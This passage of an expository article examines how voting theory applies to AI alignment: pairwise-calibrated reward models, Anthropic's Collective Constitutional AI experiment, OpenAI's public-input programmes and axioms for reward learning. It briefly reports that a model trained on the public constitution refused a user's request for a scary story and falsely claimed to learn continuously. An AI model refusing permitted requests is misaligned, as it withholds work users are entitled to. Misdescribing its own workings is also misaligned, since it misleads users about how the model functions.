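| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 2.79 | 3.06 | 2.54 |

PROSE came first every time, though on the obesity drug its lead over a prompt that contained no reviews was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.053). More seriously, the reviewers never saw the statements. GPT-4o scored them, and it also wrote them and made the predictions PROSE used to select them. Boehmer and colleagues used a different prompt for the scoring so that PROSE would not be judged by its own predictions, and they report a relatively low correlation between the two sets of predictions. The low correlation makes the test more independent, but it also means that at least one of the two methods often predicts people's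 views wrongly.

### Too few labels to model anyone

Participants in the abortion study took a median of 26 minutes to write their answers. An annotator who compares pairs of chatbot responses provides much less information, and many datasets do not record who made each comparison.

For some purposes this hardly matters. *Representative Social Choice* considers a system that learns from a random sample of individual answers to produce one collective answer to each of many yes-or-no questions. The number of answers it needs depends on how complex the available policies are and how accurate the result should be, but not on the size of the population. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many answers, and each can come from a different person. But this result applies to pooled answers, and a system that simulates individual voters needs more information.

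Conitzer and colleagues' profiles are one way to fill the gap, since data can be pooled across annotators with similar profiles. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) doubt that this works well. They cite evidence that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that language models told to adopt a particular viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers.

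One proposal is to train a small set of reward models whose rankings differ as often as people's do, instead of modelling individuals. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer one response to another, then reward models with 70 per cent of the total weight should score it higher. A set with this property is called pairwise calibrated. The method requires several labels for each pair of responses, but no record of who gave them.

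Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed depends on how much error a developer will tolerate, not on the number of annotators, so the set can be small. Finding a perfect set is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so they use a shortcut. They train one reward model on the annotators' vote shares, train a second on the errors the first leaves, and continue, adjusting the weights each time they add a model.

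They trained sets of eight reward models on four public datasets, three of which had human annotators. On held-out prompts, two to four reward models were enough to match the vote shares more closely than any single reward model could, and using more than about six brought little improvement.

The comparison somewhat favours the method, because it counts only which response a reward model scores higher. When people split 70 to 30, a single reward model therefore counts as predicting 100 to 0, even if the gap between its scores correctly indicates a 70 per cent chance. This makes sense if reinforcement learning will push the chatbot hard towards the higher-scoring response, but Halpern and colleagues did not train any chatbots on their reward models. To check that the reward models differed, they had each one rank 100 responses to the same prompt. The rankings were clearly distinct on three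 datasets and more alike on the fourth, which consisted of summaries.

Pooled comparisons do not reveal people's first choices, so a calibrated set can also misrepresent the people who provided the labels. The table compares the 23 voters with a different population that produces identical pairwise results.

| Ranking | The 23 voters | Another population |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4 | 8 |
| ACB | 4 | 0 |
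| BCA | 9 | 5 |
| CAB | 4 | 4 |
| CBA | 2 | 6 |

A set of four reward models with the second population's rankings would be perfectly calibrated to the first population, the actual voters, even though C has ten first places in the second population and only six in the first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that developers would have to ask annotators for rankings, or for their favourite among several responses.

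This matters for one of the three ways they suggest using the set, which is to train a chatbot on each reward model and pick one of the chatbots at random, according to the weights, for each request. In the example, users would get C 43 per cent of the time, although only 26 per cent of the voters put it first. The other two suggestions are to let users choose the chatbot that suits them, and to ask all the chatbots and either present their answers together or merge them into one. Asking all of them multiplies the computation needed for each answer by the number of chatbots, which is one reason to keep the set small. Halpern and colleagues also prefer a small set because a separate model for every user could leave people in echo chambers.

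## Asking the public to help write a model's principles

The systems in the previous section predict how people would judge particular responses. Developers have also asked people for general principles that a model should follow. This involves aggregating twice, first combining many people's views into a list of principles and then combining those principles into a decision in each case.

*Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) considers groups of people and machines that make decisions by pooling their preferences. Because the pooled result may be unethical, the paper asks whether the group could treat its ethical principles as the preferences of "another dummy agent", in effect an extra voter.

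### Principles as voters

The 23 voters from earlier sections show how the result can depend on whether a principle is treated as an extra voter or as a constraint. C wins their Borda count by 25 points to B's 24. Suppose a principle weighs against C and slightly supports B over A. If it is treated as an extra voter with the ranking B, A, C, B rises to 26 points and wins. If it is instead a constraint that forbids C, the voters choose between A and B, and A wins by 12 to 11.

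The extra ballot decided the result only because B was one point behind. Among a million voters, it would almost never matter. A constraint has the same force however many people object to it, which is reassuring if the rule forbids killing but worrying if it is badly drafted. Greene and colleagues discuss this danger, citing Aristotle's view that a good judge must sometimes correct the law, because following a rule strictly can lead to an unacceptable result and its writers do not foresee every case.

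They left their question open but leaned towards constraints. Basic ethical laws would be hard constraints, and other principles would be softer ones that a good enough outcome could override. They proposed replacing ordinary aggregation with "fusion", an operation that would stop preferences from overriding principles. The paper describes what fusion should achieve but not how to carry it out. The paper was an early product of a project for which the Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $275,000.

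Constitutional AI compares responses for harm using a list of principles, which in effect serve as the only voters. People can still influence the outcome by choosing the principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to shape AI, invited about a thousand Americans to do so.

### Choosing a thousand Americans

Huang, Liao and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). A survey company, PureSpectrum, recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not allow the researchers to match by race.

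To qualify, people had to say they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. The researchers added this test because participants in pilot runs without it were confused and submitted off-topic statements. They assumed it would not bias the sample too much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT is much easier than passing this test, so the sample probably represented Americans interested in AI better than it represented Americans in general.

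These choices decided who had standing, in Baum's terms. Anthropic's October 2023 post *Collective Constitutional AI*, which has the same title as the paper, reports that the team also considered recruiting through social media advertisements or groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. Each method would have produced a different group of voters, and none would have included people whom an American company's recruiters could not reach.

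### Proposing and voting in Polis

Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They saw one statement at a time and chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure". Huang and colleagues changed the usual settings so that people had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

The researchers started the list with 21 statements of their own, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Others were deliberately controversial, such as one that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Participants then submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, but this matches the number of votes per submitted statement.)

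The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions using criteria it had set in advance, and kept 275 statements. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks, and anything it thought training could not achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity." Removing that statement was defensible for a chatbot in 2023, but it meant that nobody could find out how much support the idea had.

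Polis next sorts the participants into opinion groups. It treats each person's votes as a point in a space with one dimension for every statement. Principal components analysis reduces this space to a two-dimensional map that keeps as much of the difference between people as possible. K-means clustering then divides the people on the map into groups. It assigns each person to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

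In this experiment, Polis found two groups, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid participants. Polis formed the groups only from how people voted, so they may not match political parties or demographic groups.

### The voting rule

Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a measure that the developers of Polis had devised. The score of a statement s is the product of the groups' rates of agreement:

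GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s),

with one more factor for each further group. A vote of "pass" lowers the score as much as a vote of "disagree", because only agreement counts.

This formula is the voting rule in the process. Each vote works like an approval ballot, the kind Prasad had recommended, but approvals are counted separately within each group. Multiplying each group's approval rate for a statement ranks the statements in the same order as the geometric mean of those rates would. The rule is therefore the middle version of the welfare function that Bakker and colleagues used for their consensus statements, with opinion groups in place of individuals.

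Suppose a group of 200 people and a group of 100 vote on three statements, and the constitution has room for one.

| Statement | Agree, group of 200 | Agree, group of 100 | Total | Product of rates | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuse a question | 200 (100%) | 60 (60%) | 260 | 0.600 | 60% |
| Show every side of an argument | 180 (90%) | 78 (78%) | 258 | 0.702 | 78% |
| Be polite | 164 (82%) | 84 (84%) | 248 | 0.689 | 82% |

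Ordinary approval voting chooses "never refuse a question", which has the most total votes. Group-aware consensus chooses "show every side", and a rule based only on the less satisfied group chooses "be polite".

The formula gives each group equal weight, whatever its size. One more supporter in the group of 100 raises that group's rate by one percentage point, while one more in the group of 200 raises its rate by half a point. This protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also gives each of its members more influence.

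The result also depends on how many groups the clustering finds. If Polis had divided the larger group into two groups with identical opinions, that group's rate would count twice. "Never refuse a question" would keep its score of 0.600 while "be polite" would fall from 0.689 to 0.565, so the first would overtake the second without any change in the votes. Near-copies among a chatbot's responses cause a similar problem, but here the copies are groups of voters.

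A minority that does not show up as a cluster gets no protection. If one person in ten opposes a statement and the opponents are split evenly between the two groups, the statement still scores 0.81. This could happen to people with an unusual medical condition, since few of the 275 statements would separate them from everyone else.

### What other rules would have selected

The researchers set a cutoff of 0.723. Since neither rate can exceed 100 per cent, at least 72.3 per cent of each group agreed with any statement that passed. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 per cent in each.

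*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. It is right that people who disagree with a popular principle get nothing in return, but a principle needed more than a majority to be adopted. Any statement that scores above 0.5 has a majority in both groups, and the average score was 0.64, so simple majority rule would have accepted many statements that the cutoff excluded.

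Ranking by total votes would probably have selected much the same statements, because the two groups agreed about most things. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed, so 0 means that everyone voted the same way and 1 means an even split. The median was 0.25, the score of a statement with which 80 per cent agreed, 5 per cent disagreed and the rest passed. The selection formula matters most for statements that divide the groups. For example, it excluded both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

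A proportional rule like the one in *Generative Social Choice* might have included both of the conflicting statements. If a third of participants strongly want a statement that everyone else rejects, such a rule may entitle them to a third of the list. That is reasonable for a list meant to show what the public thinks. It works less well for a constitution, because one model has to follow the whole list and the two statements would push its training in opposite directions. Consensus avoids the conflict by leaving the subject out, but the model will still answer questions that depend on it, and something other than the public's vote will determine those answers.

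The scores are too imprecise to justify a cutoff with three decimal places. If participants spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, each statement received at most about 139 votes, about 49 of them from the smaller group. With samples of this size, chance would typically shift a borderline statement's score by about 0.05. The cutoff was also close to the median of 0.70, so a fair number of statements could probably have fallen on either side of it.

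### From statements to principles

The researchers set the cutoff score at 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own, because they did not know whether training would work with a very different list. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95. They then merged similar statements and rewrote the results as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

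Several of these decisions could have gone differently, as Huang and colleagues and Anthropic openly discuss.

| Decision | What the researchers did | An alternative they discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Used Polis | Use All Our Ideas, for which they had built a prototype |
| Selection | Applied a cutoff | Keep every statement and draw the popular ones more often in training |
| Repeated ideas | Merged them | Keep them, so that popular ideas have more weight |
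| Wording | Rewrote each statement by hand | Insert the public's own words into a fixed template |

Merging repeated ideas changes their weight in training. If training picks principles at random with equal chances, an idea that appears in eight principles comes up eight times as often as an idea that appears in one. The researchers merged about a dozen statements on honesty and accuracy into eight principles, and three statements on people with disabilities into one. "Choose the response that is least scary" was its own principle, so it had the same weight as the principle against endorsing torture and slavery.

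Anthropic is unsure whether merging repeated statements was right and acknowledges that keeping them might have preserved majority opinion better. The argument for merging is that Polis shows each person only some of the statements, so people may repeat an idea without knowing it is already on the list. Even without repetition, weighting the principles equally would be a choice, because participants were never asked which principles mattered most or which should give way in a conflict.

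### How the two constitutions differ

The researchers counted about half of the ideas in the two constitutions as overlapping. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) presented this as a sign of how removed Silicon Valley can be from everyone else. The figure is hard to interpret because it depends on how broadly one defines an idea. For example, the researchers hesitated before counting a principle against sexual harassment as a match for one against harassing responses. Starting the vote with seven statements from Anthropic's constitution may also have increased the overlap.

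The public constitution puts more emphasis than Anthropic's on objectivity, on showing all sides of a question and on people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encourage good behavior, while Anthropic's more often discourage bad behavior. Anthropic's list has principles against giving the impression of medical, legal or financial authority. The public's has no close match, even though the starting list included a statement that the AI should not act as if it were giving official professional advice.

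Under four of Anthropic's principles, the model should give responses that are unlikely to offend people from non-Western or less industrialised countries. The public constitution has no such principle, although participants could vote on a starting statement about respecting non-Western perspectives, which presumably missed the cutoff. It does include acceptance of people of all races and religions. Even so, one would expect the omission from Baum's argument about standing, because the voters were American and the people those four principles protect had no vote.

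### Training on the public's list

Anthropic then trained two models with the Constitutional AI method, one on each constitution. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a small model the company sold at the time. Everything else was the same, including the random seed, the prompts and the human comparisons about helpfulness. Any systematic difference between the two models therefore comes from the constitutions. But the public had no influence over what the models learned from the helpfulness comparisons.

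Anthropic said that using the same prompts for both models was convenient for the comparison but probably a mistake, because few of the prompts may have been relevant to some of the public's principles. A principle about disabilities can hardly affect training if no prompt involves disabilities. The first versions of both models were also unusable. They answered "hey" by apologising for their previous harmful responses. The researchers fixed this by reducing the weight of the harmlessness data.

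| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge and language) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

In the last row, Anthropic's constitution leads by 22 Elo points, a difference that Huang and colleagues call only just statistically significant. The 2023 post reported no significant difference. A 22-point lead means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons, so few users would notice it.

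The public's model had a lower bias score than the other model in all nine categories of BBQ, a test that asks questions about people in situations that give too little information for an answer and measures how often a model falls back on a social stereotype. The improvement was especially large on disability, which the researchers suggest may be due to the principle about disabilities. A model trained to be impartial may also decline to guess more often, which would lower its bias score in every category. With only one model per constitution, it is hard to tell how much of a small difference is due to chance in training.

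A less expected result came from a test of political opinions, where the public's model matched Americans' answers slightly less well than the other model did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the public's model refused more often to give an opinion. The public had asked for an objective chatbot, which would not sound like the public itself. The result suggests that a model's alignment with people should not be judged by how closely it repeats their views.

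### Popular principles with unpopular effects

Huang and colleagues also wrote prompts to show how the models differed. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it happened, while the other model replied that it had no view on such a controversial claim. Most people would prefer the first answer.

Other examples show that a principle can sound good but produce bad responses. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, as the principle about being least scary would suggest. It also claimed to be continuously learning and to become smarter the more data it saw. The other model correctly explained that its knowledge came from training and did not change with new conversations. The public constitution's principle favouring responses that show learning from mistakes seems to have outweighed the eight principles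 about honesty and accuracy in this case.

The researchers chose these examples to show contrasts, so the examples do not show how often such contrasts occur. But they illustrate a weakness of voting on abstract statements. Participants who agreed that an AI should not be scary may have been thinking of threats, and nobody showed them how the principle would affect a ghost story. Huang and colleagues suggest giving future participants examples of a model's behaviour and letting them discuss the principles with one another, which Polis did not allow in this experiment.

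The experiment also did not measure how well the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) makes the same criticism of research on Constitutional AI more generally. The comparison is good evidence that changing the constitution changes the model, but much weaker evidence that a principle with 90 per cent support has the effect its supporters wanted.

### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments. In May 2023, in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), it announced ten grants of $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI published what it had learned in January 2024, in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

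One grant from OpenAI's programme went to the Generative Social Choice project, whose method for choosing a few representative statements is described in the previous section. The project, whose members included Ariel Procaccia and Sara Fish, was the programme's most direct link to social choice theory.

The Collective Dialogues team looked for policies that people with opposing views could all support. It produced guidelines for how an AI assistant should handle subjects such as vaccines, and every guideline from its US sessions had the support of more than 72 per cent of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The team grouped people by party affiliation, whereas Polis groups them by how they vote on statements. Using party affiliation makes the result easier to explain to the public, but it may miss the division that matters for a particular question.

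The two standards also differ more than they seem to. A policy with 72 per cent support in each of three groups scores only 0.72³, or 0.37, under the Polis formula, about half of what Anthropic's experiment required. A cutoff is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula and the number of groups.

Every session of the Collective Dialogues also included a small group who thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions. Majority voting produced results they strongly opposed. Requiring agreement across parties does not protect such people either if they are spread among all the parties.

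A third team, Inclusive.AI, let people show how strongly they felt by dividing voting tokens among statements. Suppose five people have ten tokens each. Three slightly prefer rule A to rule B, so each gives six tokens to A and four to B. The other two care only about B, so each gives it all ten. A would win an ordinary vote three to two, but B wins on tokens, 32 to 18.

Giving everyone the same number of tokens is a simple answer to Arrow's worry about comparing the strength of different people's preferences, because nobody can gain influence just by reporting larger numbers. But people can still benefit from exaggerating. If the three who prefer A put all their tokens on it, A wins 30 to 20. Inclusive.AI found that participants considered a method fairer and more democratic if it recorded how strongly they felt and gave everyone an equal say, but this does not show whether the method produces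 good results.

Many of the teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a constitution based on a single vote may be out of date before a company has finished training on it. Participants in the Collective Dialogues seem to have recognised this problem, since on average 85 per cent of them supported a clause calling for regular updates. Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, which is another reason to doubt that such samples represent the general public.

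### Public input on the Model Spec

After the grants, OpenAI formed a team to collect public input and build it into its models. The work focused on the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some of its revisions.

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* described a larger effort. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four responses to each of five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained each ranking. Participants did not vote on principles or read the Model Spec.

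OpenAI then asked a reasoning model to rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranker about 80 per cent of the time on average. Random rankings would have agreed half the time if OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of responses. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

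The figure of 80 per cent may overstate how well the Model Spec reflects people's preferences. As OpenAI points out, developers had already trained the ranker on data about human preferences, so it may agree with people partly because of that training. Having the same model rank the responses without the document would show how much the document contributes. The average would also be the same whether everyone disagreed with a fifth of the rankings or a fifth of people disagreed with all of them, so it can hide a minority who consistently disagree.

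OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the participants' explanations and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether the explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as participants' wish for the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read the explanations of a million people.

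Ranking responses avoids the trouble with ghost stories, because people judge what a model would write. Anthropic's participants had voted on rules without seeing their effects. A ranking does not, however, show which general rule the person has in mind. Someone who prefers a blunt answer about a conspiracy theory may want blunt answers in general, or only about that theory. OpenAI did not ask its participants whether they approved of the final proposals.

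OpenAI looked for preferences that participants widely shared and sent the resulting proposals to internal review. It did not use the complete rankings to hold an election, although they would also have allowed it to apply almost any voting rule.

### What changed

OpenAI's staff adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Some of the adopted changes only clarified wording where the Model Spec already intended what participants wanted, while others changed a principle. According to one secondary account, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), one adopted change reworded the guidance on political content. Another secondary account, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), lists tailored political content and erotica for adults as the two areas in which OpenAI did not adopt what participants wanted.

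OpenAI says that reviewers considered risks participants could not see in a single conversation, such as large-scale political manipulation. This is a serious reason, because someone who ranks four answers to one request for a campaign message cannot judge what would happen if a million people made the same request. But it also means OpenAI kept the final decision on some of the subjects where the public disagreed with it most. The company adds that public input is less likely to change the highest-level rules in the Model Spec, which users and other developers cannot override.

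Public input is still advisory at OpenAI in 2026. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, as it stood in July, the company says that it revises the Spec in response to public feedback, its experience with users and new capabilities, and that it is investing in "public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment". It does not describe a binding vote.

Anthropic's public constitution was an experiment. When announcing it in October 2023, the company wrote that Claude relied on a constitution its own employees had put together. The experiment is too old to show how Anthropic writes Claude's principles in 2026.

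### Are these efforts democratic?

The case for calling these experiments democratic is strongest for Anthropic's. Every participant had the same right to vote and to propose statements, whereas participants in the kidney study could only choose between patients that the researchers had described. Anthropic's sample was also chosen more carefully than the Moral Machine's, which consisted of visitors to its website. Huang and colleagues appeal to Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair procedure. They published their data and code, so anyone can recount the votes using a different rule.

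*Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that people can read and debate the principles in a written constitution much more easily than they can interpret thousands of choices by crowdworkers. The same is true of OpenAI's Model Spec, whoever writes it.

The limited deliberation in Anthropic's exercise is a stronger objection than the claim that a thousand people are too few to speak for a country, let alone for everyone who uses a chatbot. Citizens' assemblies are usually smaller, and many people consider them democratic. Their legitimacy depends partly on how the organisers choose the members and on whether the members have time to hear evidence and talk to one another. Anthropic's participants answered a short questionnaire, and the researchers recommend more deliberation.

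The companies' control over the process is more damaging. They chose the voters and the voting rule, removed or rewrote submissions, and decided what to do with the result. In Prasad's sequence, the public would first have agreed on the procedure, but here it entered only at the drafting stage. Huang and colleagues warn that their method does not address public input into a company's other decisions and could do harm by distracting from them.

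Anthropic's instructions told participants that the company would use the rules to "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". It did train a model on them, but this was not the Claude that its customers used at the time. Perrigo (2024), in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, asked whether the results of OpenAI's programme would bind the company. So far neither company has described a process with binding results. A government that polls its citizens carefully and then decides for itself is still only consulting them, so "consultation" is a more accurate word for what both companies have done.

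A developer could go further without handing over every decision. Before the vote, it could publish the voting rule, the cutoff and a list of subjects on which it reserves a veto, and promise to adopt everything else that passes. The public could then check whether the developer had kept its promise. The list would show how much the developer was willing to let the public decide.

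## Testing reward learning against voting axioms, and choosing by lottery

Publishing a voting rule is more useful when people know how it behaves. Voting theorists learn this by testing rules against axioms, which are general conditions like the five in Arrow's theorem. In 2020, Ritesh Noothigattu and Ariel Procaccia, two of the researchers behind the Moral Machine system, began testing the fitting of scores in the same way.

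### Four axioms for pairwise comparisons

*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) cites the Moral Machine, the kidney study and the food-donation project as its motivation. All three fitted scores to people's choices between two options. The kidney study also pooled everyone's choices, although the formula behind the scores describes one person who sometimes chooses inconsistently. The paper calls this pooling a "leap of faith" and concludes that pooled scores especially need checking against axioms.

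The results cover the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller models, among others, and assume that every option has its own score.

- **Pareto efficiency holds.** If a beats b more often than it loses to b, and also has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other option, then a scores at least as high as b.
- **Monotonicity holds.** One more choice of a over b never lowers a's score relative to any other option and never raises b's.
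- **Pairwise majority consistency fails.** Even when the majorities form a consistent ranking, the scores may give a different one.
- **Separability fails.** Two sets of data may each put a above c when the combined data put c above a.

Monotonicity was the hardest to prove. It gives annotators a reason to take part, because each answer helps the option they choose. It doesn't give them a reason to answer honestly, as the tactical votes in the 23-voter example showed.

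Bradley-Terry scores can violate majority consistency. Suppose that a beats b by 3 to 2 and c by 3 to 2, while b beats c by 10 to 1. The majorities rank the options a, b, c. The Bradley-Terry scores are 0 for a, 0.32 for b and −1.26 for c, so b comes first because its large win over c outweighs its narrow loss to a. When Noothigattu and colleagues randomly sampled three-option data with consistent majorities, the Bradley-Terry ranking contradicted the majorities 16.6 per cent of the time. The Borda theorem explains this figure, because the Borda order contradicts the majorities in exactly one case in six if each majority is equally likely to be any size from a bare half to everyone.

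Separability matters to a developer who merges data from two countries. Suppose a beats c by 6 to 4 in both. Annotators in the first country also prefer c to b by 100 to 1, and those in the second prefer b to a by 100 to 1. Each country's scores put a above c, but in the merged data the two lopsided preferences outweigh a's narrow lead over c, and the scores rank c first, b second and a third. That ranking seems reasonable given the merged data. The paper likewise denies that its counterexamples are pathological, and presents its results as qualified support for systems like the kidney exchange. It even suggests that they might justify pooling everyone's choices in the food project, which had fitted a separate model to each person.

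### When the reward contradicts every annotator

A reward model for text cannot set each response's score independently, because one network has to score every response, including those nobody has compared. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. The Moral Machine researchers had used the same form to model each visitor's preferences. A developer can build such a reward model by using a language model's internal representation of a text as the features, keeping it fixed, and fitting only the weights.

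Ge and colleagues prove that the fitted reward can rank a response lower than another even though every annotator prefers it. The following numbers adapt the construction in their proof. Six responses differ in detail and courtesy, and three of them are near-copies of the other three. (The zero points are arbitrary, so −0.01 only means slightly less detail than C.)

| Response | Detail | Courtesy |
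|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| A2 | 1.99 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| B2 | 0.99 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Sixty per cent of annotators value detail and courtesy equally, so they rank the responses A, A2, B, B2, C2, C. The other 40 per cent want as little detail as possible and do not care about courtesy, so they rank them C2, C, B2, B, A2, A. Everyone prefers C2 to C. The first group prefers it because it gains more in courtesy than it loses in detail, and the second group prefers it because it has less detail.

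If all the annotators compare all 15 pairs, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry weights are about 0.26 for detail and 0.02 for courtesy. C2 gains almost nothing from its extra courtesy and loses more from its missing detail, so it scores about 0.002 below C.

On the other 14 pairs the annotators split 60 to 40, and detail alone explains those splits almost perfectly, since A has more of it than B, and B more than C. Courtesy therefore adds little to the fit. The unanimous pair is evidence for giving courtesy more weight, but C and C2 are so similar that any reasonable change in the weights barely changes the gap between their scores. Getting this pair right would reduce the loss very little and make the fit to the other pairs worse. If C2 had its own score, the fitting procedure could raise that score without affecting the rest.

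Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with a common alternative such as hinge loss does not solve the problem, because the theorem covers a broad class of convex losses. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the result to reward models more complex than weighted sums.

The failure in this example would do little damage because the two responses are nearly identical, and at a drift penalty of β = 0.1 a gap of 0.002 changes their relative probability by only about 2 per cent. The proof relies on the copies being sufficiently similar, so it does not show that a reward model will prefer a terrible answer to one that everybody likes. Halpern and colleagues do not expect perfect agreement to be common, but they consider the axiom important because every standard voting rule satisfies it.

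Averaging the voters' weights, as the Moral Machine system did, avoids this failure. If every voter's weights give one outcome a higher total than another, the average weights will too. In the example, the average is 0.2 for detail and 0.6 for courtesy, which correctly puts C2 above C. But averaging requires a separate model for each person, which can't be learned from pooled comparisons.

### A rule that respects unanimous choices

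Some developers clean their data by reducing each pair to the majority's choice before fitting, which helps with one axiom. Ge and colleagues prove that the fitted reward then follows the majorities whenever they form a ranking that some set of weights can produce. The reward can still contradict a unanimous choice, because sometimes no weights satisfy all the majorities. The rule then has to contradict one, and it cannot distinguish a majority of 51 per cent from one of 100 per cent. Ge and colleagues also prove that every rule that uses only the direction of the majorities has this defect when the reward must be a weighted sum.

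They propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It builds a ranking in three steps:

1. Find every pair on which all annotators agree, and exclude any ranking that contradicts one of these choices.
2. Among the remaining rankings that some set of weights can produce, find the response with the highest Copeland score that can come first, and put it there.
3. Keep that response in place, fill second position in the same way, and continue down the list.

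At least one ranking always remains after the first step, because the model assumes that each annotator's ranking comes from some set of weights, and no annotator's ranking contradicts a unanimous choice. If the majority preferences form a consistent ranking that some weights can reproduce, the rule returns that ranking. It also always puts a response first if more than half of annotators do, and never demotes a winner because someone ranks it higher. Like the Bradley-Terry fit, it fails separability.

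With the six responses, the rule returns the ranking of the 60 per cent. C2 now comes above C, but the result follows the majority on every pair where the other annotators disagree. The axioms in the paper protect unanimous and majority preferences, so a rule can satisfy them all and still ignore a minority's preferences.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* illustrates this in a simulation with the same two kinds of annotators. Over 30 runs, the new rule never contradicted the unanimous preference, however few comparisons it had. But with enough data, both the new rule and the standard fit ranked A first. A is worth −2 to the worse-off group, because each of its two units of detail lowers its value to that group by 1. The survey concludes that the simulation confirms the difference in axioms but shows no improvement in the top-ranked response.

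The first step is also hard to carry out. Ge and colleagues suggest sampling annotators to find out which choices are unanimous, but if 99 per cent of people prefer one response, five annotators will all choose it 95 per cent of the time, and the choice will wrongly be treated as unanimous. A careless click can also make a unanimous choice look disputed, which removes a constraint that should be there. Ge and colleagues present the work as theory and say they were not trying to outperform existing methods.

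They also build explicitly on the 2020 paper, so this research continues the work on the early systems. Other papers have extended it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) relaxes the linear model to look for rewards that satisfy both axioms, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* studies responses that lie at measurable distances from one another.

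### What near-copies do to the Borda count

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, so A wins. The developer then adds a near-copy of B that everyone ranks just below B. The 60 per cent now rank the responses A, B, copy, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, copy, A.

| Response | Share against A | Share against B | Share against the copy | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
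| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Copy of B | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Under Borda, the better of two similar options gains points from being ranked above the other. The two floors of the Chinese restaurant had the opposite effect because similar options split their supporters under plurality. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman introduced independence of clones, the condition that voting rules should resist both effects. The early proposals for AI did not use it, but Conitzer and colleagues recommended it for RLHF in 2024.

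In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard reward fitting is vulnerable to near-copies and offer a correction. They represent each response as a list of numbers, or a point in a space, and weight it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. The fitting procedure then multiplies the loss from each comparison by the weights of both responses.

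In their illustration, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and responses at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy at a distance of 0.1 from the last corner lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the last response and its copy share the remaining 0.42. Most of the copy's weight therefore comes from the response it resembles.

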